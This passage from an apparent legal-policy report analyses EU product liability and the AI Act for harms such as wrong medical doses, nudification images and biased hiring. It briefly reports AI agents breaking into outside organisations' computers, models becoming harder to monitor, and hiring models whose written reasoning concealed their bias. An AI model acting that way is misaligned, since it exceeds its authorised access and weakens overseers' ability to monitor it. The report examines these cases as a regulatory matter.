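The patient in the dosage case has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The European Parliament and Council define "product" to include software. This covers AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud, according to the law's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret its articles. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024) reproduces these recitals. Neither the recitals nor the articles mention weights. But a component can be any item, "tangible or intangible", so a court could treat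 the model as a component of the health app without deciding whether a file of numbers is software.

Information, however, is not a product, and the recitals exclude the content of files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the old directive in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper. A column had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product.

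The app company could argue that a wrong dose is only information too. The patient's best reply is that the app produced the dose by running a model on the patient's question, not by retrieving text someone had written. According to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". The company would have a stronger argument if the app had displayed a hospital leaflet word for word. Courts cannot settle the point until they hear cases under the new law.

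Article 6 covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The Directive excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. A patient who qualifies can recover all resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost wages. National law determines whether the patient can also receive compensation for pain and suffering.

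Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider how the company presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, who its intended users are, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Under the recitals, the manufacturer of a product designed to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This rule largely rejects Matthias's conclusion that it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer of a learning machine, at least on the question of who should pay.

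Article 7 does not specify how often a model may be wrong. The public probably expects a medicine app to catch a tenfold overdose, especially since a simple filter can do so, even though the app company could point out that every language model produces some falsehoods and argue that nobody can reasonably expect perfection. People might reasonably expect less of a general chatbot that its developer never offered for medical use.

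A general warning about mistakes would give the app company little protection. According to the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as mistakes people make when not concentrating, so if patients often forget to mention their age, the app should allow for it. The judge in *Walters* gave more weight to OpenAI's warnings, though that was a defamation case in which the plaintiff had to prove fault.

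### Evidence and presumptions

The patient can see the answer but not how the app produced it. Under Article 9, someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. A saved conversation and a hospital record would probably make the patient's claim plausible. The court could then order the app company to produce its logs, instructions and dosing tests, and to compile them into a document that a non-specialist can follow. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them.

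These rules apply only between the two sides of the lawsuit, and the recitals leave disclosure by anyone else to national law. A patient who wants to see the developer's training and test records therefore has a reason to sue the developer as well as the app company.

Article 10 also requires the court to presume some of what the patient would otherwise have to prove.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Example from the dosage case |
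|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required | Defect | The app company refuses to hand over its dosing tests |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The app skips a safety check that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | The app recommends ten times the maximum dose |
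| The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | Causal link | An overdose follows a faulty dose calculation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Nobody can explain why the model chose the dose |

The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The one about obvious malfunctions resembles the rule that Ramakrishnan proposes for US courts, but it concerns a defect rather than carelessness, so the app company could not rebut it merely by showing that it had tested the app thoroughly.

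A court would also presume that a product is defective if the law required it to be able to record its own operation and it could not, because the recitals treat this as a breach of a safety requirement. This helps claimants against companies that never kept logs, but only where another law requires logging.

The presumption about excessive difficulty addresses the opacity of AI most directly. A patient would have to argue that proof is too difficult, but would not have to explain how the model works. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 65% chance that the app's advice, and not some other mistake, caused the overdose. Courts in some countries usually demand a much higher probability, but 65% might count as "likely" under the Directive, which gives no figure. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts describe the required difficulty in less demanding terms. The EU's Court of Justice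 may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

None of the presumptions establishes which company introduced the error. A presumption that the app was defective is enough against the app company, but to win against the developer, the patient also needs the court to find or presume that the model itself was defective.

### Who has to pay

The app company is a manufacturer because it developed the app. It would also be one if it had bought a finished app and sold it under its own name. It is also liable for defective components it built into the app, including the model, even if another company made them. The model's developer can be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component.

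If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. This matters because many leading developers are American or Chinese. A distributor is liable only if the patient cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. That rule might apply to a host that offers models for download as part of its business.

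When more than one company is liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. If the damages are €200,000 and the modifier is bankrupt, the app company may have to pay all of it and then seek a contribution from the developer. The app company cannot reduce the patient's compensation by showing that someone else also contributed to the harm, though a court may reduce the award if the patient was at fault. a16z's proposal would instead leave the patient to bear the cost of the modifier's bankruptcy.

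Article 15 prevents companies from escaping these duties by contract. A developer can publish its model "as is", and the app's terms of use can disclaim all liability for medical advice, but neither affects the patient's claim. According to the recitals, national laws cannot cap the damages either.

Companies can still agree among themselves who ultimately pays. For example, a small software company can ask the app company to give up its right to recover the money. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) found that the German and Slovak drafts left out the Directive's rule on such agreements. Germany's government considered the rule unnecessary because existing contract law already allowed these agreements.

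### Manufacturer's control in the closed version

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. For example, a toaster maker is not liable for a defect the owner caused by later damaging the wiring. But manufacturers can change software after they sell it, so Article 11 removes this defence for certain defects that arise while the product is within the "manufacturer's control".

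Under Article 4, a manufacturer has this control if it supplies updates, adds components or modifies the product, or if it authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control as long as it can supply updates, even if it never does.

The developer in the closed dosage case clearly has control. If its model handled doses correctly when the app launched and an update in March introduced the error, the developer cannot defend itself by saying the original model was sound. The app company remains liable too, since it agreed to build its app with a model that the developer could change.

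A developer can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update. If the model became unsafe because it lacked a necessary update that the developer could have supplied, the developer cannot argue in its defence that the problem arose after release. The recitals state that the Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but in practice a developer that leaves a known dosing fault in place would have to compensate patients injured by it.

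The Directive also gives manufacturers a development-risk defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. Suppose researchers invent a test in 2029 that reveals a dosing fault no earlier test could have found. A developer that released weights in 2027 and then lost control of them might have a defence, but one still running the model for customers in 2030 would not.

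This defence resembles Matthias's responsibility gap, but it would rarely help developers with ordinary wrong doses, which they can foresee and test for. Covington reports that Finland's draft omits the defence, while Germany and most of the other countries it surveyed are keeping it.

### When an open-weight developer loses control

It is less clear exactly when the open-weight developer's control ends. It can publish a corrected model, which looks like an ability to supply updates, so it might keep control for as long as it can post a new file. But the recitals exclude liability for missing updates where supplying or installing them is beyond the manufacturer's control, for example where the owner does not install one. The developer should therefore avoid liability if it publishes a correction and the app company ignores it, but the patient has a better argument if the developer knows of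 a fault and publishes nothing.

An open licence usually gives everyone permission to modify the model. Read literally, Article 4 might mean that this permission authorises every modification, so that all modified copies remain within the developer's control. The developer would then be liable for defects that other people introduced. The recitals suggest a narrower reading, since a manufacturer does not consent to a component merely by making its addition possible or by failing to prohibit it. But an open licence expressly permits modification. Until a court rules, developers cannot be certain that publishing the weights ends their control.

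If control ends on release, the developer remains liable only for defects that were already in the weights. It can put the patient's question to the original model to try to prove that the modifier introduced the error. It can also escape liability if the fault lay in the app's design, such as the instruction to always give a dose. In this respect, the Directive gives developers a reason to give up control, as Nobel and colleagues feared. The incentive is limited because developers are still liable for defects in the weights they publish.

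Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the developer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes a manufacturer. If product safety rules already define "substantial", that definition applies. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. The AI Act uses a different test for modifiers.

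Turning a general model into a medical adviser seems to be a substantial modification, because it changes the model's purpose and makes wrong doses more dangerous. But a careful developer would have foreseen medical fine-tuning in its risk assessment, and the modifier could then argue that its change was not substantial. It would be odd if the modifier escaped liability because the developer had been thorough. The patient might avoid this problem by suing the modifier as the manufacturer of a defective component.

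A modifier that counts as a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the defect was in a part its work did not affect. This is harder to prove for a neural network than for a car. Someone who replaces a car's brakes can show that the airbag was untouched, but fine-tuning may change weights throughout the model, and the modifier may not be able to tell which of them affect doses.

| Party | Closed version | Open version |
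|---|---|---|
| Developer | Liable for a defective model, including faults from its later updates | Liable for faults in the original weights if it released them commercially; probably not for a modifier's faults |
| Modifier | None | Liable as a manufacturer if it made a substantial change and supplied the result commercially |
| App company | Liable for the whole app, including the model | Liable for the whole app, including the model |

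Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that products supplied before the changeover stay under the old rules, although a later substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. A developer that published its weights in November 2026 could therefore argue that the old rules apply to it, and lawyers long disputed whether those rules covered software. But if the app company launches its app in 2027, the new rules will apply to the app and everything in it.

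The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the manufacturer first supplied the product, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period for the modified product. Within that period, a claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company.

### The open-source exclusion

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the recitals, lawmakers exempted this software to avoid hampering research and innovation. The exemption would normally cover a hobbyist who shares a fine-tuned model online or a university that publishes one purely for research.

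Supplying software is commercial if the supplier charges a price, or asks for personal data and uses it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Supplying a free product can also be commercial, and the recitals mention products that companies give away in sponsoring campaigns. The Directive normally excludes non-profit organisations unless they supply software as part of a business activity. Putting software on an open repository does not count as supplying it to the market unless someone does so commercially.

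The hardest cases involve companies that give away weights and make money in other ways, a strategy the recitals do not address directly. Moonshot, for example, sells access to the Kimi models whose weights it publishes. Such a company could argue that it earns nothing from the downloads. But the free weights advertise its paid service, so a court in the EU might treat them like free samples, as a US court might.

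It is also doubtful whether many open-weight models are open-source in the Directive's sense. The recitals describe software whose source code is openly shared, under licences that let anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve it. A licence that forbids certain uses, or makes large companies ask for permission, does not give those freedoms to everyone. It is less clear whether keeping the training data secret also disqualifies a model. The weights alone let someone run and change a model, but arguably not study it. The recitals mention neither weights nor training data, so the text can support either reading.

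This dispute may matter less than it appears, because the Directive's other rules also depend on commercial activity. A university that published weights under a restrictive licence might not qualify for the open-source exclusion, but it could still show that it never placed a product on the market. A company that released fully open-source software commercially would be liable despite its licence. A court would therefore usually learn more from the developer's reasons for releasing the model than from the licence.

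The exclusion does not protect a business that builds a volunteer's model into its own product. The recitals give this situation as an example, in which the business is liable for the defect and the volunteer is not. In the open dosage case, the patient can therefore still sue the app company even if the developer and the modifier both gave away their work for non-commercial reasons. This puts the cost on the company that chose the model for medical use, but it helps the patient only if the company can pay. Article 8 lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of companies that are insolvent or no longer exist, preferably without public money.

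### Harm outside the Directive

Under the Directive, discrimination by itself does not count as damage, and neither do breaches of privacy or purely financial losses. The rejected applicant in the hiring case therefore cannot use the Directive. If Jake Moffatt had relied on a European airline's chatbot, he would have needed another legal basis for recovering his money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money.

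Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so if an AI agent damaged a business's systems, the business would have to use other laws. The Directive also covers only products that someone has supplied or put to use, which generally excludes intrusions during a developer's own tests. Victims can still rely on national negligence or contract law, but they may then have to prove fault without the Directive's presumptions.

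### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help with such claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The directive could also have helped victims recover losses that product liability law excludes, including some from discrimination, wherever national law already allowed a claim.

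The Commission withdrew its AI liability proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament debated reviving it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house and wanted a liability act that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, disagreed, saying that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook, parts of which were not yet in force.

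The charger comparison supports the product liability rules that are about to apply better than it supports the 2022 proposal the Commission withdrew. If an AI product physically injures someone, the new Directive already treats its maker much like the maker of a charger. Reviving the 2022 proposal would not extend that strict liability to other harms, because victims would still have to prove fault. Van Sparrentak's proposal to cover testing would address a real gap, as would stronger rules on discrimination and financial loss.

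Kokalari's reply has a different weakness. The AI Act lets regulators demand safeguards and fine companies, but a fine does not pay the patient's hospital bill. A more persuasive argument would be that Parliament should first find out how well the product liability rules work, because no court has yet issued a judgment under them and the Commission does not have to evaluate them until December 2030. But waiting would not help people whose losses those rules exclude.

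The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute lists Axel Voss, a German centre-right member of the European Parliament, among those who see gaps in the law after the recent AI incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, maintains that the AI Act is enough to handle the risks from autonomous agents.

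## Duties of model providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to take precautions before anyone is hurt, whereas liability law mostly applies afterward. A regulator can fine a developer that never prepared the required technical file, even if its model has never given a wrong dose. The patient in the dosage case receives none of the fine, though a breach of the Act can make it easier to prove a defect in court.

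### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The Act distinguishes models from systems. Hacker and Holweg explain in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market under its own name is a model provider, even if the developer is based outside the EU. The European Commission counts a free download as putting a model on the market, just like paid access. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

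Under the Act, a company that builds a product on a model is a system provider, and a business or public body that uses a system in its work is a deployer. This meaning of "deployer" is narrower than the one this report has used so far. The health app company is a system provider, while a clinic that used the app with its patients would be a deployer. The employer in the hiring case is both, because it built its recruitment tool and uses it.

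Besides their documentation and training-data summary, model providers need a policy for complying with copyright law, and those outside the EU must appoint a representative there. System providers' heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers must manage the risks of such a system throughout its life and check that it meets the Act's requirements before supplying it. Deployers of high-risk systems have fewer duties, mostly about how they use the systems.

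### How a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can become a provider without realising it. Under Article 25, a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or starts using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that runs a few job applications through ChatGPT. They conclude that the employer immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if someone checks every result by hand.

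The original provider then ceases to be the provider of that system, but it must give the new provider information and reasonable help. It does not have to hand over documentation if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious developer has good reason to include such a statement, which would leave the employer with a provider's duties but little of the information needed to fulfil them.

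Hacker and Holweg would extend the rule about names to general-purpose models. If a firm called Prompt Company offered its staff a chatbot called "PromptCompany-GPT", Hacker and Holweg would treat the firm as the provider of the underlying model, because it is lending the model its reputation. They add that the firm could avoid provider status by choosing a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT". Article 25 mentions only high-risk systems, so a court might not accept the extension. The extension would also be a poor way to decide who should take precautions, since changing the name does not make the chatbot any safer.

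### The open-source exemption

Developers of some open models have fewer duties. According to the European Commission, a model qualifies for the exemption if it meets three conditions:

- its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and the developer does not charge for this;
- the weights, the model's architecture and information about how to use it are public;
- the model does not pose a systemic risk.

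An exempt developer does not need to prepare the technical file, write documents for businesses that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Publishing the weights is not enough to qualify for the exemption. For example, a licence that forbids commercial use would probably fail the first condition.

The Commission justifies the exemption for open models by their value to research and by the transparency that openness provides. The second reason is only partly convincing, because people cannot tell from public weights how the developer tested the model. If a company builds an app on an open model and the app counts as a high-risk system, the company must show that it meets the Act's requirements without documents that a closed developer would have had to supply.

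The exemption covers the model but not everything people build with it. A separate exception for open-source systems does not apply to high-risk systems or banned practices, and it does not remove the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine.

### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, a large-scale danger tied to the most advanced abilities, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than would be expected from the amount of computation used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

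Developers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply whether or not the weights are public, although protecting an open-weight model against theft is useful only until its release.

The case for exempting open models fails here because transparency doesn't stop a dangerous ability from spreading. Hacker and Holweg also argue on economic grounds for placing duties on the original developer, since one company can fix a problem at its source more cheaply than a thousand companies can fix it in their own products. This is especially true of open-weight models, because the developer may not know who those companies are and has only one chance to act for all of them.

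The Act is less clear about whether a model stays in the systemic-risk category as it ages. It defines systemic risk by comparison with "the most advanced" models, so a developer might argue that its model drops out of the category when better ones appear. Hacker and Holweg reject this reading because the old model remains just as dangerous and companies tend to supervise older models less. The objection is even stronger for open-weight models, since people can keep using an old copy for as long as they like.

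### The one-third rule for modifiers

Fine-tuning a model does not usually make the modifier a model provider. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the modifier becomes one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the modifier has to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

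Suppose a developer trained a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so the total is:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ calculations

A modifier would become a provider if it used more than a third of this amount, or 2 × 10²⁴ calculations. If the modifier in the open dosage case fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens of medical dialogues, it would use about 6 × 10¹⁹ calculations, roughly 33,000 times less than the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take 3.3 trillion tokens, far more than anyone would use for ordinary fine-tuning.

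The rule is easy to apply and spares small companies a lot of paperwork. However, computing power is a poor measure of danger, since a modifier can remove a model's safeguards with very little fine-tuning, without taking on any of a model provider's duties.

### The gap between regulation and product liability

The product liability rules have no such threshold. Even a small change can make a modifier a manufacturer if the change creates a new hazard. The modifier in the dosage case could therefore have to compensate the patient, even though the AI Act never required it to test or document its work as a model provider.

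Hacker and Holweg, responding to a draft of the guidelines, want to close this gap by also treating anyone who counts as a new manufacturer as a new provider. They considered treating all fine-tuning as substantial unless tests showed that the risks had not changed, but thought this would overburden small companies. Their proposal keeps the one-third threshold and adds "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review revealed a major new risk.

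One of their examples is an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. The organisation would use too little computing power to become a provider, the original developer would have had no part in the change, and a chatbot is not a high-risk system merely because it is hateful, so nobody would have to assess the result. Their test also covers changes that involve no training. Writing a system prompt would not usually make someone a provider, but creating a customised chatbot that impersonated a doctor without safeguards might.

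The proposed review of foreseeable consequences will tend to miss the unexpected changes in behaviour that, as they point out, even slight fine-tuning can cause. It would work better for the hate-speech chatbot than for a model whose modifier accidentally weakened its safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless-looking medical dialogues.

Not every dangerous change calls for duties on model providers. Hacker and Holweg discuss a maintenance assistant that looks up outdated manuals and endangers workers. They would leave this to tort law and the rules on high-risk systems, because the fault is in the documents the company chose and tests of the model might not find it. An error in the health app's drug database is a similar case.

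For now, though, the AI Act imposes few duties in the open dosage case. The developer may be exempt from most of them, the modifier is far below the one-third threshold, and the app company's high-risk duties, if it has any, have not started. The Act does not yet require tests of the app's doses, but other laws, such as those on medical devices, may.

### What is in force

In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. The delay should allow technical standards to be ready before the duties apply, according to *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, a summary on the website of Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists the new dates, which are later than those for general-purpose models.

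| Rules | Who must comply | When they apply | Maximum fine (normally whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Model providers | Since August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026; models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Telling people about AI and marking its output | System providers and deployers | Since 2 August 2026; providers of older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks | €15 million or 3% |
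| Ban on AI-generated sexual abuse images | System providers and deployers | Since 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | System providers and deployers | From 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | System providers and deployers | From 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

If the health app is a high-risk medical device, its duties under the Act will probably begin in August 2028. The employer's duties in the hiring case begin in December 2027. Some deployers will then also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

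The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for model providers, prefers to start by discussing compliance informally with a company. Its first formal requests for information, sent on 24 August 2026, concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on models, so an app company could report a model developer that refused to supply the required documents.

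### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first real test of these powers concerns AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic over a model that gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

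In September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for these companies to get their models under control (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The spokesman added that the Commission could even recall a model in an extreme case. No recall or fine had been reported by early December.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The companies could argue that the agents were still being tested. The Commission could reasonably reply that developers of models with systemic risk must also address risks that arise during development. But that duty applies to providers of models that are on the market, so the answer may depend largely on which models were involved and whether the companies had already released them.

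When the Act begins to apply matters even more for open-weight developers. If it applies only once a model reaches the market, regulators would gain their powers over an open model just as its developer loses control of it. The duty to notify the Commission about very large models reduces this problem, because a developer usually knows how much computing power it will use well before it publishes the weights. The Commission could then ask about safeguards while they can still make a difference.

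Computing power decides whether a developer loses the open-source exemption and whether a modifier becomes a provider, so both rules depend on developers reporting their figures honestly. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers object that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself, which would make both rules more credible.

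### Sexualised images from Grok and from open models

Both closed and open models can be used to cause the same harm. In January 2026, sexualised images of real people caused public outrage. Users had made them with Grok, the closed chatbot built into the social network X. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) cites a Politico report that X announced restrictions, but that these did not cover Grok's built-in assistant. Someone else could download an open image model, fine-tune it on pornography, and either make such images at home or offer the model to others as a "nudification" app that undresses people in photographs.

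Regulators knew whom to approach about Grok. In January, the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that this law covers online platforms and search engines, so it applies to Grok as part of X but not to a stand-alone nudification app. Because Grok is a closed model, its developer could also block nudification requests for every user at once.

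Regulators had fewer legal powers in the open version. They could press a large platform to remove the images if someone posted them there, but they could not use the Digital Services Act against the app that had made the images. The AI Act required deployers to label deepfakes, but a label does little to help a woman whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her.

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban applies to companies that supply systems for generating such material or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The ban also covers deployers. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) lists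 safe prompt design and ways of detecting abuse among the suitable measures, and identifies national authorities as the main enforcers.

| Party | Images made with Grok | Images made with a tool built on an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Must have reasonable safeguards, because it also supplies the chatbot | Probably outside the ban if it published only the weights |
| Business offering the tool | The same developer, together with X | Now covered by the ban, wherever it is based, if it serves the EU |
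| Platform where the images appear | X, under the Digital Services Act | Any platform that carries them, under the same Act |
| Private user | Mainly a matter for criminal law | Mainly a matter for criminal law |

The ban makes the most difference for the stand-alone app, because authorities no longer have to wait for an image to appear on a platform and can act against the app's operator even if the operator did not train the model. An open-source licence does not protect the operator. For Grok, the ban adds a specific duty to prevent such images and allows a larger fine than the rules for general-purpose models do.

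It is less clear what the ban requires of the open model's developer. The ban applies to AI systems, and weights without an interface are only a model. A developer that also published a ready-to-use image generator would probably be supplying a system and would need safeguards, but it is unclear which safeguards would count as reasonable when users can remove them. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the ban, expects filters on users' prompts, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. Such filters suit Grok, but anyone running a downloaded generator can switch them off. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026)), and the final version may settle what such a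 developer has to do.

Enforcement will also be harder for open-weight models. A fine of 7% of turnover is a serious threat to a large company but means little to an anonymous operator outside the EU, who can move the same weights to a new website. Authorities could ask a model-sharing site to remove a version made for nudification, but existing copies would keep working. The Act's duties on deployers don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so cases against people who make these images for themselves fall to the police, who must first identify them.

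## Biased decisions: who answers for discrimination

A tenfold overdose or a fake nude picture is recognisably harmful by itself, but a rejected job application usually looks ordinary. In the hiring case, any one woman the tool ranked low might have lost to a man with more experience. The bias shows only when someone compares many decisions, and each applicant sees only their own. The employer has the records to make the comparison but little reason to publish the result.

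Discrimination law puts its main duties on whoever makes the decision: employers in hiring, lenders in credit and landlords in housing. An employer is therefore responsible for its hiring tool whether it pays for a closed model or runs downloaded weights. Blaming the model is no defence, and a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 states this explicitly (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). It is less certain whether the companies that supplied the model or the tool are also responsible.

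US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of their sex, race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Most claims about biased models allege disparate impact, because a job applicant then does not have to prove that anyone intended the bias. She must show that a particular practice caused the disparity. The employer can then try to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it succeeds, she can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's needs and that it refused to adopt.

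### What selection rates prove

Suppose the tool selects 60 of 200 men and 30 of 150 women for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, and dividing the women's rate by the men's gives the impact ratio:

20% ÷ 30% = 0.67

US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. The tool would have needed to select 36 women to reach that benchmark.

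The ratio alone does not show whether the difference was due to chance. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap of ten percentage points or more would arise about 3% of the time with this many applicants. With 20 men and 15 women, the tool would select six men and three women at the same rates, and selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.89. If an employer selected 30% of 20,000 men and 27% of 15,000 women, its ratio of 0.9 would meet the benchmark, but chance could hardly explain the gap.

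The gap might also come from the jobs people applied for. The figures below add up to the same totals.

| Job | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 54 of 150 (36%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Designer | 6 of 50 (12%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Both jobs | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |

Here the tool selects men and women at equal rates for each job, and women do worse overall because more of them applied for the job that was harder to get. In the hiring case the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, so comparing men and women within each job would still show a gap. But an applicant who knew only the totals could not rule out that the gap came from which jobs women applied for, and the employer would certainly raise that explanation.

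### Three places where bias can enter

The developer's training data may contain stereotypes about who does which job. Fine-tuning can add a different bias, especially if the modifier trains the model on an employer's past decisions. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruitment tool that was trained on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The employer can also introduce bias without changing the weights, for example by telling the tool to reject anyone with a career break, which would exclude many mothers.

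These effects can accumulate. Suppose an investigator reruns the same applications at each stage:

| Version of the tool | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 29% | 0.97 |
| After fine-tuning | 30% | 25% | 0.83 |
| With the employer's rule on career breaks | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |

Fine-tuning cuts the women's selection rate by about 14%, and the employer's rule cuts what remains by 20%. Neither change alone would take an equal tool below the four-fifths benchmark, but together they do. The modifier could point out that its version met the benchmark, and the developer that its original model was nearly equal. The employer has no similar excuse, because it chose the combination and could have measured the result.

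As in the wrong-dose case, the investigator needs both sets of weights to fill in the first two rows. If the model is closed and the developer doesn't help, the employer can only compare results with and without its own rule.

### Experiments on open and closed models

In 2025 Jiafu An, Difang Huang, Chen Lin and Mingzhu Tai asked five language models to score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They assigned names at random to signal each applicant's race and sex, so differences in qualifications could not explain differences in the average scores. Four models were closed, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one, Llama 3-70b, was open-weight. The models generally gave women higher scores than similar men, but Black men lower scores than similar white men. The team estimated that these biases could change the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

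Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, also in 2025, found larger differences when they made the task more realistic. They tested closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside open-weight Gemma and Mistral models. An instruction not to discriminate seemed to remove the bias in simple tests, but it stopped working when the researchers added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring women over men and Black candidates over white ones. The models could also infer race from a candidate's college. Their written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

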